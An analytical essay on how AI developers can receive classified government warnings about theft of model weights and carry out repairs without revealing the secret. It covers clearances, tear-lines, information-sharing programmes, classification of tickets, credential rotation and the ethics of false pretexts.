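If only the security chief knows about a warning, nobody else at the company can check the chief's understanding of it. The security chief may misremember an address or misjudge which system the warning refers to. The security chief may also demand a costly shutdown on weak evidence, which the CEO must accept or refuse without hearing that evidence. If the security chief leaves, nobody else can take over.

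There are much stronger reasons not to tell many people than not to tell a second or third. The Manning and Snowden leaks show the danger of giving very many people broad access to secrets, but a company needs only a few people to know about one intrusion. An intruder who reads the company's chat is also more likely to notice a sudden rush of repairs than a private briefing at a government office. A reasonable minimum would be the security chief, an engineer who knows how the weights are stored, and someone who can approve a shutdown. If a company has only one cleared person, the agency could at least have one of its own analysts check that person's technical conclusions.

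### Whether executives should need clearances

Knake proposed different rules for companies outside the defence industry. The Department of Homeland Security would decide which companies and employees to clear, and chief executives and directors would not have to hold clearances or be American citizens. He wanted the government to give priority to staff who analyse cyber threats at the most important infrastructure companies.

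He argued that the existing rules suited defence contractors better than other companies. Many chief executives, including American citizens, were unwilling to go through a background check, and many infrastructure companies had foreign owners. When a company's clearance depends on its senior official being cleared, one reluctant executive can keep all its security staff from receiving warnings.

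The government has since moved some way towards Knake's proposal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* puts Homeland Security in charge of personnel clearances in its programme for critical infrastructure. The eCFR's general conditions for clearing a company apply unless that programme's rules say otherwise, which gives the department some room to treat executives differently. The department's approval doesn't count as a full facility clearance, so a company could not use it to qualify for classified work at the Pentagon.

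One reason to keep the requirement is that the manual makes the senior management official accountable for protecting classified information, and someone who can't read about the threats to it is poorly placed to protect it. The requirement applies even if employees read classified information only at government sites. But it seems excessive for a company that stores no government secrets and only wants to hear about attacks on its own systems.

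Knake's proposal would help a company's security staff receive warnings, but not persuade an uncleared chief executive to act on them. The government could make clearances optional for executives, offering them to those willing to go through the background check. A chief executive who declined could authorize the security chief in advance to shut systems down if a warning arrived.

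## Separating the usable part of a warning from the secret

An agency can either remove the secret from a classified warning and send the rest to the company's uncleared engineers to act on, or leave the secret in and have cleared people use the warning on the company's behalf.

### Declassification, downgrading and tear-lines

Everyone at the company may read declassified information. Downgrading information moves it to a lower classification level, such as from Top Secret to Secret, which helps a security chief who holds only a Secret clearance but not engineers who hold none.

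Agencies seldom want to declassify a whole intelligence report, so an officer can instead write a tear-line, a passage that gives the substance of the report without identifying sources, methods or other operational details. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the rules in September 2012 as Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The directive still appears in ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, which carries a note that the agencies' policies are under review.

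A tear-line must carry fewer restrictions on distribution than the report it comes from, but it needs a lower classification only "when possible", so it may still be classified. The company should therefore ask specifically for an unclassified one.

Reports containing threat information should normally come with a tear-line. If a report has none, or the tear-line omits something important, another agency can request one. Suppose NSA wrote the report and the FBI is dealing with the company:

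1. The FBI sends a request to NSA's designated contact, explaining who would receive the tear-line and how they would use it.
2. The FBI marks the request routine or urgent. NSA generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. An urgent request must concern an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or the United States, including its critical infrastructure.
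3. The FBI may propose wording. NSA must look for ways to accommodate it, but nobody may use the wording without NSA's approval.
4. If NSA refuses, it must give reasons. The FBI can appeal to the head of NSA, and the head of either agency can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

The company has no formal part in this procedure, but its security chief can influence the wording by telling the FBI agent during the briefing which details the engineers need most. For instance, they might need the name of the stolen account but be able to manage without the network address.

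Agencies may leave several kinds of information out of a tear-line, including compartmented intelligence and counterintelligence. A warning taken from a foreign service's server would probably count as both. But when a raw report identifies a specific American target or method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tear-line with it. A report that names an AI developer as the target appears to qualify. NSA would then have to write a version the engineers could read, but it could keep the text vague.

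### The 2015 Act

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress encouraged agencies to release more and told ODNI and the departments of Homeland Security (DHS), Defense (DOD) and Justice (DOJ) to write procedures for sharing cyber threat information with companies. The resulting *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, 2016) encourages agencies to use tear-lines but leaves classification decisions to the agency that produced the information.

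The procedures also let officials close a case without notifying the victim if a notification would harm an operation, if they lack the staff, or if they have no secure way to communicate with the company. They must record the reason. An AI company with no cleared employees therefore gives officials another reason not to notify it.

The Act was in force in early November 2026, but only until December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). It was due to expire in September 2025 and has briefly lapsed twice since then, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal over free speech concerns. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but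 the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

A lapse would not stop agencies from writing tear-lines, because the 2012 directive predates the Act and rests on other authorities. A lapse would matter more to companies that want to send the government their own data, because the Act protects them from some lawsuits. It also gives them an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment for commercial information (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).

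### From a secret report to an unclassified sentence

Here is an invented version of the report that NSA might write about the server in Ohio:

> Top Secret, compartmented. Files on a server used by Unit 12 of the foreign service show that its officers copied 400 gigabytes from the company's model-weight store between 3 and 9 March. They logged in to the account backup-07 with a stolen password and sent the data in 50-megabyte pieces to 203.0.113.24, a server rented in Ohio. In a note dated 2 April, an officer complains that a third of the files are missing and asks for a second attempt before June.

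NSA might release one unclassified sentence:

> In late February or March, an intruder may have used a backup account to copy large files from your model-weight store to an outside server.

| In the secret report | In the sentence | Effect on the engineers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Account backup-07 | "a backup account" | They must check and reset every backup account |
| 3 to 9 March | "late February or March" | They must search five or six weeks of logs instead of one |
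| 203.0.113.24 | "an outside server" | They must look for unusual transfers instead of a known address |
| 400 gigabytes in 50-megabyte pieces | "large files" | They may look for a few big transfers and miss thousands of small ones |
| Unit 12 | Nothing | They can't judge how skilled or persistent the intruder is |
| A second attempt before June | Nothing | They don't know how soon they must finish |
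| NSA can read the unit's server | Nothing | None |

The engineers can still lock the intruder out of backup-07 by resetting the password of every backup account, even if they don't know he used that one. They will have much more trouble finding what he took, because the data left as about 8,000 small uploads, which could look like ordinary backups. An officer who knew how engineers search logs might add "possibly in many small pieces" to the warning. Many thieves split files this way, so the phrase would reveal little about NSA's source.

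The most serious omission from the warning is the planned second attempt. The plan appears only in the unit's own notes, so even a hint of it could expose the source. NSA could instead recommend that the company finish its repairs within two weeks, without explaining why.

NSA could leave the foreign service out of a tear-line, but it could not blame a criminal gang instead, because the directive requires a tear-line's facts and judgments to be consistent with the original report.

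The engineers might receive the Ohio address separately from the classified report. The FBI sends companies unclassified technical bulletins, called FLASH reports, about current threats. If NSA agreed, the FBI could include the address among 200 suspicious ones in a FLASH report sent to many companies. The engineers could then search for all 200 without knowing which one appeared in the classified report. This would be safest if investigators had also found the address in another case.

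Some government offices routinely rewrite intelligence for companies. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, describes a Treasury office that does this for banks. The office writes unclassified versions of intelligence about threats to the financial sector and shares them once the department's intelligence staff have verified them. It is less clear who would do this for AI developers.

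If NSA will not release enough information, the FBI can give people at a victim company temporary clearances to see specific technical details, but they may not pass those details on. Several programmes and proposals try to avoid this limit by having someone with a clearance use the secret on the company's behalf.

### A provider filters the company's traffic

Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), the government gave secret indicators, the technical traces of an intruder, to accredited telecommunications companies, which used them to protect their customers. CISA's fact sheet *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2021) describes what customers could buy. A provider could block connections to malicious websites and filter out malicious emails. It could also watch records of which machines were exchanging data and alert the customer to suspicious traffic.

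If a provider's list had included the Ohio address in early March, the provider could have raised an alert while the files were leaving. Matching traffic against the list is automatic, so an indicator works as soon as the provider installs it. Getting the indicator from the agency that found it takes longer. The provider sees only traffic that crosses the network it watches, and it could not have known that someone had stolen the password to backup-07.

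The provider's cleared staff knew the indicators, but the customer's engineers did not. The government did not monitor the customer's network, although the provider could send the government limited, anonymised information if the customer agreed.

Companies were slow to sign up. Knake blamed this partly on the "black box nature" of the service, since customers could not tell what the provider had blocked or why. That makes it hard for a company to judge whether the service is worth paying for. It also weakens security, because if a provider blocks a connection from an infected machine without telling the customer, the machine stays infected and the intruder can try another address. Alerts would help, but an alert without an explanation may not persuade anyone to take a server offline.

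An AI developer would have had to meet few requirements to use ECS. Any organisation based in the United States could enrol by contacting a provider, apparently without having cleared staff. The developer would have had to route traffic from its weight store through the provider's network, which could be awkward if the weights were in a cloud company's data centre.

It is unclear whether anyone can still buy the service. CISA has archived its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, which may not reflect the agency's current programmes and gives no closing date for the service.

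### Cleared analysts search the company's data

Under the Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), electricity utilities put sensors on their networks and send the data to analysts who can compare it with classified intelligence. According to a 2016 description by ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ, the analysts wrote classified and tear-line versions of their findings in parallel, so nobody had to request a tear-line afterwards. The programme also produced indicators that companies' computers could read automatically.

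In the Ohio case, an analyst would find about 8,000 transfers from the weight store to the secret address. The analyst couldn't send the company a list of the transfers but could, with NSA's agreement, tell it that one of its storage machines had sent out thousands of files of the same size. The engineers would then find the address themselves in that machine's logs, so they would be free to discuss it.

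The analysts learn a great deal about the company under this arrangement, while the engineers learn only where to look. The search could be quick, but the analysts will have data from early March to search only if the company joined before the theft or kept its old logs.

An AI developer would have to decide what to send. Records of all its traffic could reveal information about its customers, so it would do better to put the sensors around the weight store, where there should be little customer data. It would also have to trust the government with detailed knowledge of its network, which a company in dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has been, might hesitate to do. The 2015 Act's legal protections matter most here, and a company might be reluctant to build such a system while Congress renews them for only a few months at a time.

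CRISP was running in 2016, but its current state is uncertain. CISA runs a comparable intrusion-detection programme called CyberSentry, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency has proposed cutting the programme's budget by 75%.

### Company staff work beside government analysts

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2021), a group of executives who advise the president, proposed a Critical Infrastructure Command Center. Cleared employees of energy, financial and communications companies would work there around the clock, with remote access to their own companies' systems. Government analysts would sit beside them with access to intelligence systems. Other industries could join later.

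A government analyst could show the Ohio address to the AI company's analyst within minutes. The company's analyst couldn't enter it into her company's search tool, but she could list every outside address that received data from the weight store in March and look for the right one by eye. The council also suggested a platform for confidential searches across government and company data. This would be much faster, but the intelligence agencies would have to approve it.

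The company's analyst would see the evidence, and the engineers would receive only her recommendations. The council expected such analysts to have "credibility" with their companies' leaders, which an unexplained alert from a telecommunications provider would lack. They could also help the government decide what to declassify, because they would know how much information engineers needed, at a minimum, to act.

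Such a centre would be hard for an AI developer to staff. Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, and all of them would need clearances and a good knowledge of the company's systems. A developer with few cleared staff might be able to send someone only during an incident. Remote access also creates a new route into the company, so it should let analysts read the logs but not copy model weights.

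The Command Center appears never to have opened. The government had a smaller version in 2016, when companies that signed a research agreement with Homeland Security could get access to its cyber operations floor and have staff considered for clearances. Perhaps the closest current equivalent is CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which officials and companies plan responses to threats together. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's budget proposal would cut roughly $29 million from the collaborative and a related data-sharing project, and the agency expected the savings to come from contract efficiencies.

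### A classified network for cleared staff

DIBNET-S, the classified network for defence contractors, lets the Pentagon send cleared employees the context of a threat electronically instead of arranging a meeting. Knake writes in *On Cyber Information Sharing, It's the Medium Not the Message* that other companies received classified briefings quarterly at best. Contractors also use the network to coordinate their response when an intruder has broken into their ordinary systems and might be reading their email.

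The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center supports the network by analysing malicious software and helping companies respond to attacks. Knake (2019) told a House subcommittee in *Preparing for the Future* that this help was crucial to the network's success, because companies share more when they get something useful back.

The network would solve only part of an AI developer's problem. Its portal operates at the Secret level, so NSA would have to downgrade the Ohio report before sending it. Cleared employees could then read the warning quickly and discuss it with officials, but they would face the same limits on using it or passing it on. The company would also need approved equipment and a suitable place to use it.

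Membership is another obstacle, because the programme exists to protect the Pentagon's information on contractors' networks. An AI developer with a defence contract might qualify, but protecting its own model weights from theft would be outside the programme's main purpose.

Knake wanted Homeland Security to extend the idea to other critical industries, starting with a pilot in which a few financial companies would use secure phones, laptops and encryption cards to send Secret information over the public internet. He argued that the president and the department already had the legal authority to do this. Paying to clear more people was a harder problem, and he suggested letting the department charge companies fees and keep the money.

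A pilot of that size would suit AI, since only a few companies develop the leading models. The developers could also warn one another about an intruder, if the government allowed it. IC OIG reported that the Cyber Crime Center was still running the contractors' programme in 2023 and 2024, but Knake's extension appears to remain a proposal.

### Whether wider sharing exposes sources

Intelligence agencies object that wider sharing puts their sources at risk, and Knake accepted much of this argument. He thought declassification was slow largely because there was usually a good reason to keep the information secret.

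Engineers need only the instruction to make a repair. "Reset every backup password" contains none of the intelligence behind it, so an agency can have hundreds of people working on the repair while only a handful know about the evidence.

An action can also give away a secret. If the company blocks only the Ohio server, the foreign unit may wonder how the company picked out that address. The company could instead let the weight store send data only to a short list of approved addresses. This would stop the same transfer, along with transfers to servers that NSA has never seen. The foreign unit would also learn much less from it, because it is a sensible precaution for any AI developer. It takes more work than blocking one address, because engineers have to find out which connections the store needs.

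The reply works less well when engineers have to search for something. They can reset passwords without knowing which account the intruder used, but they need either a good clue or a lot of time to find 8,000 small uploads among months of backups. An agency that won't release the clue should offer to have cleared analysts do the search.

Agencies can also remove so much from a warning that the rest is hardly worth sending. Only about 130 companies were using the government's automated feed of unclassified indicators when Knake wrote. He thought this was probably because companies could get similar information elsewhere.

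The people who have to approve an instruction also sometimes need more than the instruction itself. In his testimony, Knake argued that companies need to understand who is targeting them, why, and what the attacker may do next. An engineer can reset a password without knowing any of this, but a chief executive deciding whether to shut down the weight store for two days has much more reason to ask.

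## Ordering repairs without giving the reason

Suppose the company in the Ohio example has 3,000 employees, 20 of whom hold clearances. One of the 20 is the security chief, and the others work on government contracts. On 14 April, FBI and NSA officials tell the chief in a secure room that a foreign service copied files from the weight store in March, using a stolen password for the account backup-07. They add that the password still works and that the service wants to try again before June. About 40 engineers run the store and the machines around it, and none of them has a clearance.

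The chief can tell these engineers what to do, but not what the officials said. Responses to intrusions often start outside the victim's security team. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023), written for civilian federal agencies, covers responses that begin with a notice from law enforcement or another third party. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, recommends telling everyone with recovery duties about the plans and the authorisations they need. The chief can explain both without mentioning the warning.

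### Agreeing on actions and words

Before leaving the room, the chief should ask the officials, for each planned repair, whether the company may carry it out, when, and what the chief may say about it. Otherwise the chief will have to guess whether an order to reset one particular password counts as a disclosure.

The officials may want the company to wait. NSA can keep reading the foreign unit's server only as long as the unit doesn't suspect it, and the FBI may be following the same intruder through other companies' networks. In the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), several agencies warn that a response on one network may lead intruders to hide their access to others and may disrupt ongoing investigations.

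The company would rather remove the intruder than leave him in place. NIST tells organisations to balance a quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker. Some organisations divert him into an isolated system to study him, but NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous because he may extend his access or break into other systems. NIST advises talking to the legal department first, but the chief here can do so only in general terms.

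The nondisclosure agreement limits what the chief may reveal but doesn't put NSA in charge of the company's servers. Still, a chief who ignores the officials' timing could expose the source, and would probably be told less next time. In this case, the chief and the officials agree on a deadline of 26 April, twelve days after the briefing, and NSA lets the chief announce it without giving the reason.

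They also need to agree on an answer to the engineers' most likely question, whether someone has broken in. "No" would be false, and "I can't say" comes close to "yes" when the speaker is known to hold a clearance. The officials might approve something like "We assume that somebody may already have a password, and we're securing the store on that basis." Many security teams always work on that assumption, so the answer is true and ordinary.

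### Which actions give the secret away

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, labels its technical information according to what recipients may do with it. The labels run from PAP:CLEAR through GREEN and AMBER to RED. According to ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions*, a recipient may block a network address marked CLEAR or GREEN, but not one marked AMBER or RED. Analysts may use RED information on a dedicated workstation disconnected from the working network. They could search copied logs there for the address without doing anything the intruder might notice.

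The officials could sort the company's repairs in a similar way:

| Action | What it could reveal | When to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a year of logs | Almost nothing, since companies should keep them anyway | On the first day |
| Search all transfers out of the weight store | Little, if the search covers every account and address | As soon as the logs are safe |
| Replace every credential for the store | Little about the source, but the intruder may guess that the company is looking for him | After the search, in one evening |
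| Let the store send data only to approved addresses | Little, because it is a normal precaution | The same evening |
| Rebuild every machine that can reach the store | More, because companies rarely rebuild so many at once | The same weekend |
| Reset only backup-07 | Which account the warning names | After engineers find signs of misuse themselves |
| Block only the Ohio address | That someone has linked the address to the theft | After engineers find it themselves |
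| Suspend one engineer | That someone suspects this engineer | After the agency agrees |

An action reveals little if people often take it for other reasons. Companies replace all their credentials after a reorganisation, before an audit or when a policy requires it. Blocking one rented server in Ohio reveals more, because companies rarely have a routine reason to do it.

Broad actions take more work and cause more disruption. In this company, 160 accounts can open the weight store, so the engineers must replace 160 credentials to hide the chief's interest in one. Some of those changes will break programs that nobody remembered were using the old credentials. The company bears that disruption, while much of the benefit goes to NSA and to the intruder's other victims. The chief could reasonably ask the officials for something in return, such as a promise to check afterwards whether the repair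 worked.

### When a ticket becomes classified

Engineers at a large company work from tickets, which are written tasks in a shared system, and a ticket's wording can make it a classified document. Only an authorised government official can make the initial decision to classify information. But under eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, employees of cleared companies make a derivative classification decision whenever they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" something already classified. They must mark the new text consistently with its source.

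A ticket that reads "Replace every credential for the weight store by 26 April" contains nothing from the warning. "Start with backup-07, which someone has misused since March" paraphrases a Top Secret, compartmented report, so the ticket is Top Secret and compartmented as well. "Start with backup-07" states no fact about the intrusion, but an engineer could easily infer one, so the chief should leave it out unless the officials have approved it.

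Tickets that are harmless individually can also reveal classified information when read together. One might ask for extra logs from 3 to 9 March, a second for a review of backup-07, and a third for a list of traffic to hosting companies in Ohio. Anyone who read all three could reconstruct most of the warning. Since officials may classify such a combination, one person should review the whole set before any ticket goes out.

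Marking the ticket correctly wouldn't help, because the company's ticket system isn't approved to hold classified information. Leaving it unmarked would be worse. Markings warn holders how much protection the information needs, as eCFR's *§ 117.14 Marking requirements* explains, and an engineer who sees none may forward the ticket to the whole team. The system may also have already sent copies to email, phones and backups. The company would then have to find every copy, possibly while the intruder was reading them.

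When only a small part of a document is classified, the eCFR recommends putting that part in a separate addendum. The chief could likewise keep a page in the agency's secure room explaining which tickets matter most and why. An agency analyst could use it to check the plan, and a successor could read it if the chief left.

Two other rules limit what the chief can do if the secrecy starts to look pointless. Leaked information remains classified, so if a newspaper published the warning, the chief couldn't tell the engineers that the story was accurate. A cleared company can challenge a classification it considers improper or unnecessary, but it must keep protecting the information in the meantime. It can appeal to a government panel if it gets no response within 120 days. Here, that would be 12 August at the earliest, more than two months after the planned second theft.

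These rules apply to contractors. A chief whom NSA briefed as an individual, outside the industrial security system, would still be bound by the nondisclosure agreement and should write tickets with the same care.

### Preserving the logs and searching them

On 15 April the chief orders engineers to copy all available logs from every system connected to the weight store and to keep them for a year. The company normally deletes logs after 90 days, so it would have lost the entries for 3 March on 1 June. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), agencies from five countries recommend keeping logs for at least a year. They also recommend collecting evidence before making any repairs, because some of it exists only in a machine's memory and disappears when the machine restarts.

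The engineers record which programs are running and which network connections are open, and they store copies of these records where the company's ordinary credentials don't work. The Chinese groups that the FBI described delete logs and switch off logging, so an intruder who could reach the copies might destroy them too.

About a dozen engineers plan the repairs using new laptops and accounts that aren't connected to the main network. Everyone else sees only the tickets. The engineers stay off the main network because intruders sometimes break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners list discussing a response over the affected network as a common mistake.

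The chief then asks for a search of every transfer out of the weight store since January. Without a list of suspicious addresses to start from, the engineers can work out what normal traffic looks like and examine whatever differs from it in time, destination or file size. None of the intruder's 8,000 small uploads looks unusual by itself, but on average one left every 76 seconds for seven days, all to the same place. If the engineers add up the traffic by destination, they will see that the Ohio server received 400 gigabytes in a week and almost nothing before or since.

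The engineers will have other things to explain too. Suppose the list contains 31 outside addresses, of which 29 belong to known suppliers. One of the remaining two turns out to be a test server that a researcher forgot to switch off, and the other is in Ohio. The engineers must not visit or probe either address to identify it, because that can alert an intruder.

A search limited to the systems that store model weights could miss a second way in. NIST recommends checking other likely targets beyond the known one for signs of an intruder, because a superficial search may let the intruder continue undetected elsewhere. At an AI company, those targets would include the machines that train models, the accounts of the people who run them, and the system that issues credentials.

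### Replacing credentials and rebuilding machines

Resetting every password on the first evening is another of the common mistakes the five agencies list. An intruder probably holds several sets of credentials, and if some stop working he can switch to others or create new ones. The FBI advisory recommends finding out how far he has got, where possible, and then removing all his access at once. The advisory dealt mainly with break-ins at telecommunications companies, but its reasoning applies to any intruder who has more than one way in.

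The delay leaves backup-07 working for another ten days, even though the chief knows that the thief wants to come back. Quietly cutting an affected account's privileges can reduce the risk, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests doing so when responders don't want to alert the attacker. The chief can't single out backup-07, but can have engineers limit each of the company's 12 backup accounts to sending 5 gigabytes a day to outside addresses. Copying another 400 gigabytes through one account would then take 80 days. If the logs show that someone is currently copying weights, the chief should cut the connection immediately.

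On the evening of 25 April, the engineers cancel all 160 credentials and issue new ones from clean machines. They also end every open session, since a session that began with an old password may survive the change. On a Windows network, an intruder who has reached the server that checks logins may be able to forge them. If so, the engineers have to reset the password of that system's master account twice, letting the first change spread before making the second, because the account keeps its last two passwords.

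The company can also reduce access while it replaces credentials. Anyone who hasn't opened the weight store in the past 90 days doesn't get a new credential, which cuts the number of accounts from 160 to 50. Accounts that belong to programs, including all the backup accounts, can no longer log in the way a person does. The store can now send data only to approved addresses. None of these orders mentions backup-07 or Ohio, but together they would have made the March theft much harder.

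During the previous week, the engineers built replacements for the 60 machines that can reach the store, and they now move the work to the new machines. They check the backups for signs of tampering before restoring anything from them. They keep the old machines for investigators rather than wiping them.

Rebuilding may not be enough against a very capable intruder. NIST says the hardware of every compromised system may need to be replaced when such an intruder hasn't revealed all his methods. The chief knows that the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service, but the engineers don't, and they may reasonably think that replacing working hardware wastes money. This is one of the few points in the repair where the intruder's identity matters. If the chief can't get permission to disclose it, the chief needs enough authority to order the replacement anyway.

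### Checking that the repair worked

Before putting the new machines into service, the engineers check them for traces of an intruder and confirm that they restored everything correctly. They compare each machine's settings and basic software with approved versions. An outside firm can then try to break in without knowing why the company hired it.

The old accounts can serve as an alarm. If the engineers give each program an account with a new name and leave the old one disabled but monitored, any attempt to log in to an old account such as backup-07 will stand out. Some attempts will come from forgotten programs inside the company. An attempt from an unknown outside address would be good evidence that a thief still has the password, and the company would have collected that evidence itself.

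The chief should also return to the secure room and ask whether NSA has seen any sign that the foreign unit still has access, which the company can't learn by testing its own systems. NSA may decline to answer, and a lack of new activity on the server might mean only that the unit has moved its notes elsewhere. The chief should still request this follow-up at the first briefing, when the company's cooperation gives NSA a reason to agree.

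### What an observer can infer

An engineer, a journalist or the intruder reading company chat may see the order to replace every credential and wonder what caused it. Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much the order should change that person's beliefs about the cause. The numbers here are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

Suppose that a classified warning exists in 2% of months, and that the chief orders a full rotation, the replacement of every credential, in 90% of those months. The chance of a warning in a month with a rotation is:

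P(warning | rotation) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × r)

Here r is the share of months without a warning in which the company rotates its credentials anyway. The result is easier to see by counting 10,000 imaginary months:

| | Rotations otherwise rare (r = 2%) | Rotations otherwise common (r = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a warning | 200 | 200 |
| Rotations in those months | 180 | 180 |
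| Months without a warning | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Rotations in those months | 196 | 3,234 |
| Chance that a rotation accompanies a warning | 180 of 376, or 48% | 180 of 3,414, or 5% |

The chief behaves identically in both columns. An observer who sees a rotation should put the chance of a warning at almost even if the company seldom rotates its credentials, but learns very little if the company rotates them about every third month. A company that wants this protection has to start rotating regularly before it receives a warning, because by 15 April it's too late to build a history of routine rotations.

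Rotations on a fixed calendar provide less cover than their average frequency suggests. If everyone knows that they happen on the first Monday of each quarter, one on 25 April stands out however many came before it. Irregular dates work better, though they annoy engineers more.

The intruder knows that he has broken in, so he has more reason than an ordinary employee to suspect that the company has received a warning. If he thought this 20% likely beforehand, a rotation would raise his estimate to 92% at the company that seldom rotates and 41% at the one that rotates often. Frequent rotation still helps, but 41% may be enough to make him hurry, which gives the engineers another reason to remove all his access in one evening.

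The calculation considers only whether a rotation happens, but observers also see its scope and timing. An order covering only the weight store, issued on a Saturday night the week after the security chief spent a morning at an FBI office, is stronger evidence of a warning than a routine order. Other actions add to the evidence. Suppose the chief also orders a mass rebuild in 90% of months with a warning, while the company otherwise does one in 5% of months, independently of its rotations. An observer who sees both a rotation and a rebuild should raise the estimated chance of a warning from 5% to 50%, even at the company that rotates often.

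The model also does not distinguish a government warning from the company's own discovery of an intruder. An intruder who loses access may conclude that the engineers found him, which does little harm to NSA's source. He would need a further clue to suspect that someone was reading his unit's server, which he might get if the company blocked only an address that appears nowhere in its logs.

AI companies already impose many restrictions that staff can't trace to a particular event. Constantin, summarising the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. One more limit on access to the weights would attract little attention there. Rebuilding 60 machines would be more noticeable, because these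 existing restrictions are physical barriers.

### If the engineers find the intruder themselves

The engineers may rediscover the Ohio server, meaning that the broad search leads them to it without any help from the warning. They can then discuss its address freely, put it into their search tools, hire investigators and tell the FBI what they have found. Their own finding also gives them a reason for the repairs, so they no longer need one from the chief.

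Rediscovery also makes some revealing actions safer. On 15 April, blocking the Ohio address would have suggested to the foreign unit that someone had told the company about it. Once the address is in an engineer's report, the block has an ordinary explanation. The company still shouldn't rush to block it, since the thief can rent another server in minutes and the engineers would lose track of him. But it can now base the decision on what helps the investigation, with less concern about exposing the source.

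The law mostly favors the company. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received and meets the usual requirement of government ownership or control. The company's own logs, which engineers searched without using the classified warning, appear to meet neither condition.

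The chief's part in the search complicates this, because the company had received classified information through the chief before the search, and an official might argue that the chief used it to steer the engineers. The same rules state that contractor information "previously identified as classified" keeps its classification, and NSA's report also contains the facts the engineers have found. The better reading is that the classification covers the government's report and not the company's record of its own traffic. But the chief shouldn't have to win that argument later, so at the first briefing the officials should approve the scope of the search and confirm in writing that the engineers may freely use whatever they find.

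The chief then can't steer the search. If the engineers overlook backup-07, the chief can't tell them to look again at that account, but could order a second review of all 12 backup accounts if the officials had approved it. When someone presents the Ohio address at a meeting, even unusual confidence from the chief could hint at what the warning said. It may be better to have another manager run the search and report the results.

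The engineers will often have nothing to rediscover. The company may never have recorded the traffic, or the intruder may have deleted the entries. The engineers may also find a different intruder and assume they have solved the problem. The chief should therefore go ahead with the rotation by the agreed date, whatever the search finds.

Once the search finds evidence of a theft, the chief can no longer keep the whole matter private. NIST reminds organisations to make any notifications required by law or contract, and the company's lawyers can now examine the evidence and decide whether to tell customers, investors or regulators. The chief should warn the agency before any such notice goes out, because the foreign unit will read it too.

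### Withheld reasons and false ones

So far the chief has only withheld the reason, giving either no explanation or a true but incomplete one. For example, "We're reducing the number of accounts that can open the weight store" is true whatever the cause. The chief could also give a public reason. Constantin reports that Anthropic disclosed, in a filing before its November 2026 stock listing, that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it. A company that had published such a statement could cite it when limiting access to the weights, as long as the risk was one of the reasons.

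Giving a false reason is different from giving none. For example, the chief might falsely announce that the whole operation is a drill or that an outside auditor has demanded it.

The case for such a pretext is serious. A drill explains the urgency, the odd hours and the separate laptops. Staff are used to drills and don't expect a reason for them. An intruder who reads the announcement in company chat may do nothing until it's over. If he discovers how the company learned about him, NSA may lose its ability to see other victims, whom nobody else can warn. Compared with that, deceiving staff about a password change for a few days may seem a small wrong, especially if the chief plans to tell everyone the truth when the government allows it.

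But engineers behave differently when they think they are in a drill. One who finds strange logins to backup-07 may assume they are part of the exercise and leave them alone. Others may restore the old accounts on Monday because the drill has ended. A manager with a training run to finish may ask to postpone, and the chief would then have to tell a second lie to explain why a drill can't wait. A fake audit can do damage for longer, because the false reason may end up in records that customers or insurers later rely on.

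If the engineers find out that the reason they were given for a repair was false, they may doubt the next announcement too, even one about a real emergency. Engineers who are given no reason can at least know that there is one they haven't heard, which a false reason would hide from them. How willingly people follow unexplained orders is a separate question.

The case against using a pretext is stronger than the case for it, especially during the search, when the chief depends on engineers to notice things and judge what they mean. Changing a password takes less judgement, so a lie about the reason would do less harm, but a plain instruction with a deadline would work about as well.

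The security chief can get much of the benefit of a fake drill by holding a real one. The company would adopt a policy that lets the chief call unannounced exercises on live systems, in which engineers replace working credentials, reduce access permanently and report anything suspicious as a real incident. If the company had already run several of these exercises, the chief could call another on 25 April and describe it accurately. A review of access to the weight store is also a real audit if someone carries it out and acts on the findings. The chief still couldn't truthfully say that the date was random or that nothing had prompted the exercise or audit.

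## Whether engineers carry out unexplained security orders

The chief's order gives the 40 engineers a deadline but no reason. The repair depends on whether they obey, do the work well, and leave it in place. An engineer can obey and still fail at either of the others, for example by replacing a password on time but changing only one digit, or by closing a connection on Saturday and reopening it on Tuesday because a colleague complained.

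Obedience is the easiest of the three to secure. Once the company cancels all 160 old credentials, anyone who wants to keep working in the weight store has to get a new one. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a similar approach on the internet, which was to quarantine a vulnerable system until its owner repaired it. Ordinary warnings had produced "disappointing remediation rates". But a company can't force engineers to think carefully about a problem they don't believe exists.

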